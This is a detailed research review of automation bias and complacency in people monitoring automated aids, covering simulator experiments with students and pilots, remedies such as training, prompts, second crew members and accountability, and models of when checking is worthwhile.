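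A link between feeling accountable and checking more does not establish that one causes the other. A careful pilot may do both, and a pilot who remembers checking may find it easier to say afterwards that he felt responsible. Comparing instructed with uninstructed pilots avoids these problems because the experimenters chose who received the instruction, and that comparison showed no clear benefit. The instruction may have added little to the responsibility the pilots already felt as professionals in charge of an aircraft.

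### How much the instructions covered

The groups received quite different combinations of warning, duty and means.

| Group | Told about reliability | Duty | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students with the aid | The aid could miss events or give faulty information; gauges and map always accurate | Respond to every event; free to verify the aid, but under no explicit order to do so | Gauges and map on the same screen; ten seconds for each gauge event |
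| Students without an aid | Gauges and map always accurate | Respond to every event | The same |
| Airline pilots | Reminded that five other indicators would show an engine fire | Fly the aircraft; some had an added instruction about accountability | Cockpit instruments |
| Students in the scenario studies | Exact percentages for the computer and the gauges | Choose what to do | Both readings in the written description |

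The students with the aid received the clearest warning of all the groups that had to search for events themselves. The pilots were reminded of the other signs of a fire, but Aviation Today mentioned no warning that the alerting system might be wrong. The pilots' results are therefore better evidence that knowing how to verify an alert is not enough than that warnings fail.

Only the scenario students received a precise failure rate for each source, and they used it sensibly. A precise warning still might not have helped in the flight task. The scenario students could immediately apply the percentages to a conflict they had just read about. A student in the flight task who knew that the aid missed 6% of events would still have had to decide repeatedly whether to look at a gauge when nothing seemed wrong.

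### How far the results extend

The students took part for course credit, and missing an event had no consequences for them. The gauges also returned to normal by themselves. In a real plant or aircraft, many faults persist or get worse, which gives people more time to notice them. The 41% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often a professional would miss a lasting fault.

The sessions were also short, and the aid failed to announce an event or gave a wrong instruction about once every five and a half minutes, far more often than an airline would accept. Students therefore had many chances to learn that it was fallible. Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment with a single failure suggests that frequent failures did not cause the effect, although it could be much larger or smaller when failures are rare.

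Students with the aid also differed widely from one another. The variance that Skitka reported implies a standard deviation of about two events, roughly what it would be if every score from zero to six misses were equally common. Some students must have caught nearly all the unflagged events and others very few, so an employer could not assume that any particular person would miss the average of about 41%. Because each student faced only six of these events, the experiment cannot show how much of the spread reflects lasting differences between people and how much was luck.

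As in the earlier experiments, every student who had the aid was warned, so the results do not show what effect the warning had. Unwarned students might have missed four or five of the six events instead of two or three. Skitka and Mosier varied the instructions in separate experiments.

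## Attempts to fix it by instruction, prompts, a second person and accountability, 1996–2001

Between 1996 and 2001, Mosier and Skitka tested several remedies that an airline could adopt without replacing major equipment. They told people more firmly to check the aid, put a reminder on the screen, added a second person, and held people accountable for their performance.

A single experiment, which Skitka reported to NASA in 1998 and Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, tested instruction, prompts and a second person. In it, 144 students flew the same kind of simulated flight as the 80 students in the earlier experiment. Forty-eight worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, which made 96 one- or two-person crews. Each crew completed four flights, during which the aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong directive (a message recommending an action) on six other occasions.

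As before, the experimenters warned everyone that the aid, though quite reliable, could make mistakes, and told them that the gauges and map were always accurate. They also stressed that the students' job was to perform accurately.

### From permission to an order

Skitka's usual instructions allowed students to verify the aid's directives but didn't require it, so a busy student could reasonably skip the check. In the new experiment, the experimenters gave a third of the crews the usual instructions and told the rest that they must verify every directive. Half of the crews who got this order also got a short lesson on automation bias. The experimenters explained that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, described omission and commission errors, and advised students to keep watching the gauges and map even when the aid gave no prompt.

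| Instruction | When the aid gave a directive | When the aid was silent | Average commission errors out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual wording | Students could check it | No specific advice | 3.84 |
| Must verify | Students had to check it | No specific advice | 3.31 |
| Errors explained | Students had to check it | Keep monitoring | 2.59 |

Half the crews also saw the word "Verify" with each directive, as a reminder at the moment when they needed to check.

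The crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unflagged events, or 31%. Skitka found no significant difference in omission errors among the three instructions, between crews with and without the prompt, or between pairs and people working alone.

The order to verify and the "Verify" prompt had little chance of reducing omission errors, because both depended on the aid giving a directive, and it gave none when it missed an event. Skitka had intended both mainly to reduce commission errors. Of the three instructions, only the lesson covered what students should do when the aid gave no directive.

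The lesson reduced commission errors by about a third compared with the usual wording. Skitka reported that it also worked significantly better than the bare order to verify, but her figures do not support this. Commission errors varied widely within each group (the standard deviations were 1.61, 2.12 and 1.72), so with 32 crews per group, two averages must be about 1.1 errors apart to differ significantly on the test she used. The lesson and the usual wording differed by 1.25, but the lesson and the order by only 0.72. The test statistic she gave for the effect of training, 12.80, is also more than three times what these averages and standard deviations would produce, so the report probably contains a mistake. Crews given the lesson together with the order did better than crews merely permitted to check, but it is uncertain whether explaining the errors added anything to the order.

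The prompt had no significant effect on commission errors either, which is more surprising because it appeared when a student needed to check. But it appeared with every directive, right or wrong, so it didn't help students tell which ones to doubt, and they may soon have stopped reading it.

### Why a lesson might help with one error only

One possible reason is that students have an occasion to check when the aid gives a directive, but not when it is silent. To apply the lesson then, they must repeatedly decide to look away from the moving target and check the gauges and the map, and most of these checks will find nothing wrong.

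The ten-second limit makes this harder. A student who glanced at the gauges every 30 seconds would catch only about a third of the unflagged gauge events, and would have to look every ten seconds to be sure of catching them all. A student could therefore take the lesson seriously, check more often than before, and still miss many events.

The experiment did not test this interpretation. A researcher could test it by sounding a tone at regular intervals, independently of the aid, to signal people to check every instrument. If people miss unflagged events because nothing prompts them to look, the tone should help where the lesson did not.

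The lesson might also have made students less willing to obey any directive, without making them look at the gauges more. That would reduce commission errors and leave omission errors unchanged. Skitka could have detected this effect by counting how often students refused correct directives, but her analysis covered only omission and commission errors.

### A second person

Skitka had reasons from research on groups to expect a second person to help, and reasons to expect the opposite. Two people have two chances to notice an event. The presence of others can also make people work harder, which psychologists call social facilitation. In a 1920 experiment by Floyd Allport, 93% of participants thought of more word associations when they worked beside others than alone. Robert Zajonc later proposed that the presence of others strengthens a person's most likely response. If the students' habit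 was to watch the gauges, a partner should have made them watch more closely.

However, people often put less effort into a task they share with others, which psychologists call social loafing. Harkins and Szymanski found in 1989 that people working in groups of three made more than twice as many errors detecting brief flashes on a screen as they did alone. A related idea, diffusion of responsibility, is that each person feels less obliged to act when others could. But someone can loaf while still feeling responsible, for instance because nobody can tell who did the work.

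In each pair, one student acted as pilot and the other as co-pilot, and the experimenters told both that they were responsible for monitoring. The pilot used the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot had 75 multiplication problems to solve, which stood in for an airline co-pilot's navigation and radio work.

The formula for a human backup also applies to two people. If each student in a pair watched as well as a student working alone, and their misses were independent, the pair would miss an event only when both students missed it. To produce the overall average of 1.85, students alone would then have missed about 2.6 of the six events (43%) and pairs about 1.1 (43% of 43%, or 19%). Given how much the crews varied, an experiment of this size would almost certainly have detected such a difference, so the result is good evidence that the second student was not a full, independent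 backup.

This result is much weaker evidence that the second student was no help at all. Skitka and colleagues wrote in the published abstract that teams and solo performers were "equally likely" to miss unflagged events, but a non-significant difference can't establish that.

The experiment also cannot show that social loafing was the cause. The co-pilots had arithmetic to do, and having other work had been enough to make people miss events in the experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues. A co-pilot who noticed an event still had to alert the pilot, who had to press a button before the gauge returned to normal. To isolate loafing, the experimenters would have needed students who did the co-pilot's arithmetic and monitored the gauges alone.

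### How much a null result from 96 crews can show

The experiment combined two crew sizes, three instructions and two prompt conditions, for 12 combinations with eight crews in each. Half the crews also did the flights in a different order, and Skitka included this in her analysis, so each of the resulting 24 groups had only four crews. That is far too few to show whether, for example, the lesson worked only for pairs who also saw the prompt.

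The main comparisons used more of the data. Skitka compared 48 pairs with 48 people working alone, 48 crews that had the prompt with 48 that did not, and three instruction conditions of 32 crews each. The following estimates of what these comparisons could detect are rough and use her reported standard deviation of 1.81 for omission errors.

If a second person had cut omission errors by a third, the experiment would have had about an even chance of finding a significant difference. If the lesson had done so, the chance would have been only about one in three. The lesson cut commission errors by a third compared with the usual wording, so it could have cut omission errors by the same proportion and still have produced the published results. The experiment was more likely to detect an effect on commission errors because students made more of them, so a one-third cut meant a larger drop in the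 number of errors.

Skitka did not report the average number of omission errors for each condition, so her report does not show whether the crews who received the lesson did slightly better, slightly worse or the same. An airline deciding whether the lesson was worth an hour of training would find those averages and their margins of error more useful than the finding that nothing was significant.

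### Professional crews

In 2001, Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues published a companion study they had run at NASA Ames with professional pilots in two-person crews. These pilots had cockpit instruments to check, and monitoring was already part of their job. Some crews received explicit training about automation bias, and some saw prompts to verify automated information. The researchers found no effect from either the training or the prompts.

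Crews still made both kinds of error. After a false engine-fire warning, pilots "remembered" signs of fire that had not been there, as the solo pilots had in the earlier study. The presence of a second pilot evidently did not prevent this false memory, although a colleague who had been through the same alarm might be a poor independent witness.

As Skitka noted, the study had no pilots working alone, so it could not measure how much the second pilot helped. The researchers could compare the crews only with the solo pilots in the earlier study, and any difference might have had other causes. The results from professional pilots are better evidence that crews of two still miss events than that they do no better than a pilot alone.

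Mosier still hoped that teams could help. In *Addressing the Challenges in NextGen Decision Making*, a report on future cockpits for the Federal Aviation Administration, Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu (2012) suggested that team training and crew resource management may be the best way to keep pilots vigilant. In crew resource management, crew members share information and challenge each other's decisions. The report also proposed training pilots to cross-check each other's judgments.

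This is compatible with the student results, because those students had no training in working as a crew. The experimenters made both members responsible for everything and let them decide how to divide the monitoring. An airline can assign specific checks to one pilot, such as reading certain instruments aloud at fixed points in the flight. This would prompt the pilot to look at the instruments even when the aid gave no alert, but neither study tested such a procedure.

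### Making people answerable

Accountability differs from the responsibility the crews were given. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) follows earlier writers in defining responsibility as an obligation set in advance, and accountability as readiness to explain one's conduct to others who matter. An employee can therefore have a duty to monitor without ever expecting to be asked how they did it.

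Accountability seemed promising because the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues had found in the 1980s that people who expected to justify their judgments gave less weight to whatever they had heard first, were less overconfident, and considered evidence more thoroughly. A 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock found that the benefits were usually greatest when people learned before deciding that they would be accountable, and did not know their audience's views. But most of this research concerned judgments, and Mosier and colleagues acknowledged in 1996 that nobody had yet established how far the benefit extended to performing a task.

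Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, found that people who felt accountable for their accuracy or performance were less prone to automation bias. Like the pilots' questionnaire answers, this was only a correlation with how accountable people felt, so it did not show that making people accountable reduces the bias.

In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published a stronger test, in which the experimenters decided who would be accountable and for what. In it, 181 people who were not pilots flew the simulated flights with an automated aid. Some were accountable for their overall performance, some for the accuracy of their responses, some for their speed and some for their tracking with the joystick. The experimenters told a comparison group that nobody would record its performance. Participants heard the usual, permissive wording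 about checking directives.

Participants held accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer omission errors and fewer commission errors than the comparison group, but those held accountable for speed or tracking did not. Mosier and colleagues reported in 2012 that accountable participants also verified information more often, and that those who verified more made fewer errors.

Making people accountable for overall accuracy is the only remedy from these years that reduced omission errors in a controlled comparison. It also addresses one weakness of the lesson, because it gives people a reason to look at the gauges even when the aid is silent. Accountability for tracking instead gives them a reason to keep looking at the target. The differences between the groups' results suggest that people directed their effort to what they expected to have to explain.

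Students in the comparison group were told that nobody was recording their work, which may have made them try less hard than usual. Few employers tell their staff this. Part of the difference might therefore come from reduced effort in the comparison group, and accountability might add less for workers who already expect someone to notice their results. This is less likely to explain the whole effect, because the groups answerable for speed and tracking also expected to be assessed, yet they made no fewer errors than the comparison group.

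Accountable students responded as quickly as the others, which Mosier and colleagues saw as a sign that checking took little time. But response times do not include time spent looking at the gauges when nothing is happening. Students would have to take that time from the tracking task, so properly estimating the burden of checking would require comparing how well the groups followed the target.

Similar treatment had no significant effect on the airline pilots in *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), even though the experimenters had turned the video camera away from the comparison group. In 2012, Mosier and colleagues suggested that professionals must internalise accountability rather than simply have it imposed on them. They recommended that airlines build a culture that supports this and teach pilots which indicators to check. The claim about internalising rests on pilots'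 own reports of how accountable they felt, the same kind of evidence that made the 1996 results inconclusive.

### Later tests of accountability

Few researchers followed this up. In 2019 Wilkins found only two published studies of accountability in people working with automation, the 2000 experiment with students and one by Shah and Bliss. He left out the experiment with airline pilots, so his summary of the evidence was too favourable.

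Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, asked 52 students to identify friends and enemies in a simulated combat task with an automated aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared when students were held accountable. With an average of 13 students for each combination of reliability and accountability, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. It also measured errors in identifying what was on the screen, including errors from following bad advice, so it provides little evidence about whether accountability makes people search when an aid is silent.

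Wilkins tested whether accountability works when no authority figure is in the room. The earlier experiments had a researcher present, which may have influenced participants. He had 40 people play a simulation in which they could share resources with an automated agent. He told half of them that they would be interviewed afterwards and the other half that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly in how much they shared and in their own and the agent's scores. They did not differ significantly in reported workload or in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions, which was his measure of accountability.

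Wilkins called the results inconclusive. His instruction changed behaviour but did not clearly change the feeling that was supposed to cause it. Sharing resources with an agent is also a very different task from monitoring an aid for missed events.

He also pointed out that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last. Students in a short experiment don't have time to find out whether anyone will really question them, but an employee who has worked for years without having to explain a check may stop expecting to.

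Omission errors can also be harder to detect at work than in the laboratory. The laboratory computer recorded every event the aid failed to flag, so the experimenters knew what each student had missed. At work, if the aid and the person both miss an event, there may be no record that it happened. A manager can ask an employee to justify a response to an alarm but not to explain missing an event that nobody has discovered. To hold people accountable for omission errors, an employer would need a second source of information, such as a later inspection or test events inserted without the employee's knowledge.

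### Whether training and instructions can prevent automation bias

The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The experiments support this if "prevent" means eliminate, since every remedy left a substantial number of errors. But the claim is too broad if it means that training and instructions have no effect. The lesson reduced students' commission errors by about a third, and a reduction of that size may still be worth having.

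The accountability experiment is an even clearer exception. Its participants used the same simulation and gauges and differed only in what the experimenters had led them to expect about their performance, yet some made fewer errors of both kinds. A reviewer could classify accountability as a motive rather than an instruction, but an employer would introduce it in much the same way, by telling staff what they will have to answer for.

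The evidence for the review's conclusion is stronger for omission errors alone, but still incomplete. Neither the lesson that told students to monitor without being prompted nor the explicit training given to professional crews produced a detectable improvement. But the student experiment could easily have missed a useful benefit, and both studies tested only particular forms of training, so their results don't show that every kind fails.

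The students' training was brief and mostly verbal. They heard an explanation, saw a demonstration and practised for five minutes. Mosier and colleagues reported in 2012 that just warning people about a bias does not eliminate it, and that training with feedback on people's own decisions has had some success. The flights gave students little such feedback on the events they missed. Later researchers let people experience an aid's failures during training, with more encouraging results.

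In Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), Skitka said there were no quick and easy answers, but suggested that the most immediate step was to point out the potential errors during training. Her own experiment supports this advice for commission errors, but the remedy had shown no measurable benefit against omission errors.

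## Neglect or a sensible use of attention, 2000–2015

The remedies of the 1990s were all based on the idea that people who miss events that an aid fails to flag check too little. In 2000 Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people supervise machines, objected that nobody had shown this. Someone watching several displays can look at only one at a time, so even a person who divides their attention as well as possible will sometimes miss a brief event. A miss alone therefore doesn't prove that they checked too little.

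The objection applied directly to the 1993 experiment. Parasuraman and colleagues had inferred complacency mainly from the malfunctions participants missed, without working out how often an ideal observer would have looked at the gauges or how many malfunctions that observer would have missed. In 2003 Moray called operators complacent if they check less often than the ideal observer, eutactic if they check as often, and sceptical if they check more often. A sceptical operator may catch every event and still do the job badly, because the extra checks take time from other work.

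### When a check is worth making

Elementary decision theory gives a simple version of the ideal. Let p be the probability that a look will reveal an unflagged event that the person would otherwise miss. Let L be the loss from missing it, and c the cost of looking, which is whatever the person's other work loses in the meantime. On average a look saves p × L, so it pays when:

p × L > c

Suppose an operator has other work to do and a gauge to watch. The aid fails to announce one event every ten hours (600 minutes). Each event lasts one minute, so looking every minute would catch them all. Missing an event costs $300, so each look is worth $300 ÷ 600, or 50 cents. Looking away from the other work costs 20 cents in a quiet minute and $2 in a busy one. Half the minutes are busy.

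| Policy | Hourly cost of looking | Hourly loss from missed events | Total | Unflagged events missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never look | $0 | $30 | $30 | 100% |
| Look every minute | $66 | $0 | $66 | 0% |
| Look only in quiet minutes | $6 | $15 | $21 | 50% |

An operator following the best policy misses half of all unflagged events. An experimenter who knew only the miss rate might call this operator complacent, even though checking more or less often would give a worse overall result.

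If the aid improves and misses only one event in 100 hours, a look is worth 5 cents and the operator should never look. Every unflagged event goes unnoticed, at an average cost of $3 an hour. If a miss costs $3,000 instead of $300 and the aid misses events as often as it did originally, a look is worth $5 and the operator should look every minute, busy or not. Moray and Inagaki's objection is therefore weaker where a missed event could kill someone, unless such events are extremely rare or looking away from other tasks is also dangerous.

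The rule also shows why warning people and making them responsible may change so little. A warning that the aid is "not completely reliable" gives them only a vague idea of p, and making them responsible for monitoring does not reduce c. Experimenters in the early 1990s also told people to concentrate on other tasks, which increases c.

Whether infrequent checking is sensible depends on whose losses count. An operator whose employer measures output gets less work done with each check, while a passenger or patient bears most of the loss from a missed event. The operator can therefore check often enough to suit their own incentives but far too rarely for the people who depend on them. The accountability experiment of 2000 fits this explanation, because students who expected to answer for their accuracy had more to lose from a miss, and they missed fewer events.

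### An ideal observer for the flight simulation

Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson, of the University of Toronto, tried to calculate ideal monitoring for the 1993 task. They had already repeated the experiment with an eye tracker. They told participants that the automation would sometimes fail to correct a malfunction and that the gauge, tracking and fuel tasks were equally important. The gauges were always in view and each uncorrected malfunction lasted ten seconds, but participants were not told when they had missed one. Participants whose automation was always 87.5% reliable detected the fewest failures and looked at the gauges less than those whose automation was always 56.25% reliable or alternated between the two levels.

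Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, assumed that a person can look at one display per second and that performance on each task depends only on how often the person looks at it. They measured this relationship by having a few people look at one display at a time in step with a metronome. At each rate of looking, they recorded the share of automation failures missed, or the share of time the target or the fuel was outside its limits. They then calculated how to divide the looks among the tasks to minimize the sum of the three shares.

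The ideal observer looked at the tracking task about every 1.5 seconds, the gauges every 4.3 seconds and the fuel every 8.5 seconds. These intervals were almost the same whether the automation was 87.5% or 56.25% reliable. Bagheri and Jamieson did not expect anyone to match them, since people have to look away from the screen to press keys.

Participants whose automation had constant high reliability divided their attention less efficiently than the others, but they improved over the sessions. Bagheri and Jamieson considered this improvement inconsistent with complacency, presumably because growing confidence in the automation should have made monitoring worse. The improvement is evidence against a steady decline in monitoring. But Moray defined complacency as looking too rarely, and participants who improved may still have been looking too rarely.

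The ideal rate of checking also depended heavily on how they scored the tasks. Their model penalised the share of failures missed, so missing two out of two received the same penalty as missing seven out of seven. If each missed failure carried a fixed penalty instead, the ideal rate would be higher for the less reliable automation, because each check would be more likely to find a failure. Weighting the three tasks differently would also change the ideal rate. For example, the 1992 report's instruction to focus on tracking and fuel would lower it for the gauges, though by an unknown amount.

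### Whether "complacency" explains anything

Other critics wanted to drop the word "complacency". In 2004 Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel, who wrote about accidents and human error, used automation complacency as their main example of a "folk model", an everyday notion presented as science. They argued that folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into things that someone can measure, that no observation could refute them, and that people soon apply them to situations far from the ones that first suggested them.

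The charge of circularity is that "complacency" describes a failure without explaining it. For example, an investigator may say that a crew missed a warning light because it was complacent, when his only evidence of complacency is that the crew missed the light.

Moray and Inagaki had also objected on moral grounds, writing that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator, when the behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design". *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes this passage and describes an analysis by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch of the causes of accidents and near misses among track workers since 2005. "Complacency and over familiarity" was the most common factor, appearing in 75% of cases, so it does little to distinguish one case from another. The analysis did not concern automation, but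 it shows how widely investigators use the label.

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 to Dekker, Hollnagel and their colleague David Woods. They defended the concepts of trust in automation, mental workload and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening around them). They argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, bodily signals and ratings, separately from the person's performance. Researchers can then test whether trust measured before an aid fails predicts the person's response, so the concept can be refuted.

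This is a good defence of complacency as an explanation for misses where someone has measured checking independently of the misses. The gaze recordings of air traffic controllers meet this condition, since a controller could have looked at the radar often and still missed the conflict. Accident reports seldom meet it, because investigators rarely have a record of where anyone looked.

### Counting the checks people made

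Researchers in Berlin found a more exact way to measure checking. Their participants supervised a space capsule's simulated life-support system, which automatically controlled oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity until something broke. An alarm then signalled the fault, an aid displayed its likely cause, and the participant had to order the right repair. Tank levels, flow rates and graphs stayed hidden until the participant clicked on them, so the computer recorded all the information each person consulted.

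An alarm usually signaled a fault, so participants generally had to check whether the aid's diagnosis was correct rather than whether it had missed a fault. Their errors were usually commission errors, in which they ordered the repair for the wrong fault. These experiments therefore provide only indirect evidence about events the aid fails to flag, but they measure checking far more precisely than the earlier experiments did.

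In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey worked out which readings a person needed to confirm or reject each diagnosis. They compared this list with the readings that 24 participants opened before ordering a repair. This met Moray's demand for a standard that did not depend on whether anyone had made an error. But their standard was complete verification, which is stricter than the rule p × L > c. A person with a reliable aid and other work to do could fall short of it by sensibly skipping a reading.

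All participants were warned that the aid could fail, and some also saw it give wrong diagnoses during training. Those who had seen these errors checked more of the necessary information than those who had only been warned. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of all participants followed it. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey ran a companion study on the effects of an aid that missed faults, in which 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis.

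Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, reviewed both studies before describing two larger experiments. Most of the people who followed the wrong diagnosis had tended to accept the aid's diagnoses without fully verifying them. Only a minority of those who checked everything necessary made the error. The gap between 21% and 75% is harder to interpret because it comes from two separate experiments. People who have seen an aid fail to report a fault may learn to distrust it when it reports nothing, but still trust the diagnoses it gives. If so, failure training would have to include each kind of failure that people are likely to meet.

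### Looking without taking in

In the first of the 2012 experiments, 56 engineering students each spent two sessions of four and a half hours on the task. They learned to diagnose the faults by hand and passed a test before being introduced to the aid. The experimenters told those who would use it that it was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. During the experiment, the students also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute.

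Fourteen students worked by hand. The other 42 had one of three versions of the aid. One only named the fault, another also listed what to do, and the third carried out the whole procedure once the student approved. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly over two hours and then gave a wrong diagnosis.

These students were far from negligent by the Berlin standard. Over the 18 correct diagnoses, they opened an average of 93.5% of the information they needed, and this share did not fall over time. They did stop opening readings that were useful but not essential, which Manzey and colleagues considered sensible because the students had learned which checks mattered.

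The students also checked less when checking took more work, as the simple rule predicts. They completed about 98% of the necessary steps when they could verify a fault from two readings and 93% when they needed three or four. For the hardest faults, they also had to adjust the system and watch what happened, and the share fell to 91%. However, this drop came mainly from students whose aid carried out the repairs. They usually opened the readings but skipped the adjustments. Verification took the same steps for everyone, so effort alone cannot explain why this group skipped more of them. These students no longer adjusted the system during repairs, and may have carried that habit into checking.

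When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 students using it (43%) followed it. Only one of the 14 students working by hand misdiagnosed the same fault, so the fault was not especially hard to diagnose. These errors did not differ significantly between versions of the aid, but with groups of only 14 students, the study could easily have missed a difference.

Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. According to the computer's timings, students who rejected the diagnosis spent longer than usual on each reading once the numbers stopped agreeing with the aid, while students who accepted it spent no longer than they had when the aid was right. Those who accepted it had apparently kept checking without taking in the results. The timings don't rule out other explanations, because a student who saw the contradiction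 and dismissed it might also have moved on quickly.

### What one failure taught

The second experiment partly tested which explanation was right. Another 88 engineering students received the same training and warning, then used the version of the aid that carried out repairs. The experimenters stopped the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected the final, wrong diagnosis. They asked what diagnosis the aid had given, which readings the student had opened and how those readings compared.

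Of the eleven students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, six had not opened everything they needed. Of the other five, four could not correctly report what they had just looked at. Three of those four said the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but it had been much lower. The fifth student knew all the contradicting facts and followed the aid anyway, and he could not clearly explain why. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall everything they had checked.

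The false memories resemble those of the airline pilots who "remembered" signs of an engine fire, but they arose within moments of the decision, and a computer record contradicted them. Eleven errors are too few to estimate how often people look at a reading without taking it in, but they show that a record of checks can overstate how well people monitor. Moray's standard concerns how often people look, so the five students who opened every necessary reading were not complacent by that standard.

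The experiment also tested the effect of experience. Half the students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The aid then diagnosed either 5 or 20 faults correctly before the final wrong diagnosis, which was the second failure for these students and the first for the rest.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
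| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

All 88 participants had been told that the aid could fail and that they should check it. Seeing it fail once cut the error rate by about three-quarters. This estimate is fragile, because one more error in the group that had seen a failure and one fewer in the other group would have left no significant difference. But the group that had seen a failure also checked more. Among students in the longer session, those who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary information, compared with 92.0% for the others. This improvement lasted about two hours.

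The students' trust in the aid fell sharply after the early failure and recovered slowly as the aid kept giving correct diagnoses, but they continued to check almost everything. An employer who asked them how much they trusted the aid would have wrongly concluded that the effect of the failure was wearing off.

This is the best evidence from these years that a demonstrated failure has an effect that a verbal warning does not. But it comes from students studied for a few hours, and the failures were wrong diagnoses, which at least prompt a person to check. It does not show whether experiencing one event that the aid failed to flag would keep someone watching a quiet gauge for months.

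### Wrong advice and missing advice

People often make the most errors the first time an aid fails after a long period of working reliably, which researchers call the first-failure effect. The 2012 results fit this pattern, with 20% of students deceived by a first failure and 5% by a second. The effect is hard to measure because each participant can experience only one first failure, so experiments need many participants. Averaging over repeated failures will hide the effect.

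In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) compared two ways an aid can fail for the first time. Participants diagnosed faults in another simulated life-support process, with a control group working unaided. For the others, the aid gave perfect advice over several trials, then unexpectedly gave either wrong advice or none.

Correct advice had made diagnosis faster, more accurate and less tiring, but wrong advice and missing advice each undid some of these benefits. When the aid gave no advice, people took longer to diagnose the fault and were somewhat less accurate. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. Wickens and colleagues treated the harm from wrong advice as automation bias and the harm from missing advice as complacency, and concluded that automation bias was the greater problem.

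That conclusion does not show that unflagged events are the lesser danger in monitoring. Someone who is already diagnosing a fault and expects advice can see that none has come and start work unaided. A person monitoring gauges has no such cue when the aid misses an event. Wickens and colleagues noted that research on alerting systems had found false alarms causing more trouble than misses, which is not the pattern that might be expected of silent failures. Results from one kind of aid or failure evidently do not carry over directly to another.

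They advised that an aid should indicate when its confidence is lower. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter had tested this in 2006 with 30 flight instructors, who each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. An aid helped them detect and respond to ice on the wings or tail. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability. The others also saw a continuously updated display of its confidence in its current judgement. Pilots with the display had fewer stalls caused by ice, and more often reversed their first response when it was not working.

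In terms of the rule, a figure for overall reliability gives a person an average p, while a confidence display shows when p is higher than average. The person can then save most of their checks for when they are most likely to find something. For events the aid fails to flag, this works only if the aid can detect that its evidence is poor, for instance because a sensor is iced over. Otherwise, it will display high confidence even when it has missed an event.

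### The 2010 model

Parasuraman and Manzey had by then proposed a single model of both kinds of error in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. It treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of the same shift of attention. The shift depends on the person (for example, their attitude to technology), the situation (especially how much other work there is) and the aid (its reliability, how constant that reliability is and how much of the job it does). It makes the person check less, or with less attention. Nothing goes wrong while the aid is right, but when it fails the person may make either kind of error.

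The model also includes feedback. A person who skips a check usually suffers no harm, because the aid is usually right. If it is right 99% of the time, 99 of every 100 skipped checks make no difference. The person grows more confident and skips more checks, a pattern some researchers call learned carelessness. Noticing a failure lowers trust, and Manzey and colleagues found that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to repair the damage from one wrong one.

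People discover unflagged events mainly by checking, so those who rarely check will tend to underestimate how many the aid misses. Suppose an aid misses 6% of events and its user notices a third of those, for an apparent miss rate of about 2%. If checking is worthwhile only when the aid misses more than 3%, the user will decide to check less, notice even fewer misses, and take this as confirmation. Such a person follows the rule correctly but with poor information, and it is hard to say whether they are neglectful.

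Evidence for the feedback is mixed. Trust rose with uneventful use in the second 2012 experiment, but the share of necessary information that students opened did not fall significantly over two hours in either experiment. Students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses were also no more likely to accept a wrong one than those who had seen five. A few hours may be too short to test the model, which is meant to describe habits that people form over months or years.

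A computer model published ten years earlier suggests that feedback from experience can explain much of complacency. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a network of simple connected units, of the kind psychologists use to imitate learning. Although it has no feelings of self-satisfaction, the network reproduced the basic complacency effect, the benefit of varying reliability, the effect of a more complex task and the benefit of periodically returning control to the person. This does not prove that people produce these results in the same way.

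### Telling the two accounts apart

The rational account explains many of the findings. In 1993, people who had no other work to neglect while they looked at the gauges caught nearly all the malfunctions. People who had seen the aid fail checked more. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a failure rate from a short record, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After 20 correct diagnoses, it gives a failure rate of 1 in 22, or about 5%. If there was also one early failure, it gives 2 in 23, or about 9%, which makes each check worth nearly twice as much.

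By the same calculation, the estimated failure rate after only five correct diagnoses is 1 in 7, or about 14%, so if the account were right, people should have checked much less after 20 than after five, but they did not. The account also does not easily explain why, in 1993, constant reliability produced so many more misses than varying reliability when the average number of unflagged malfunctions was the same. Variation may leave people less sure of the failure rate and so give them a reason to keep checking, but a vague warning should then have a similar effect.

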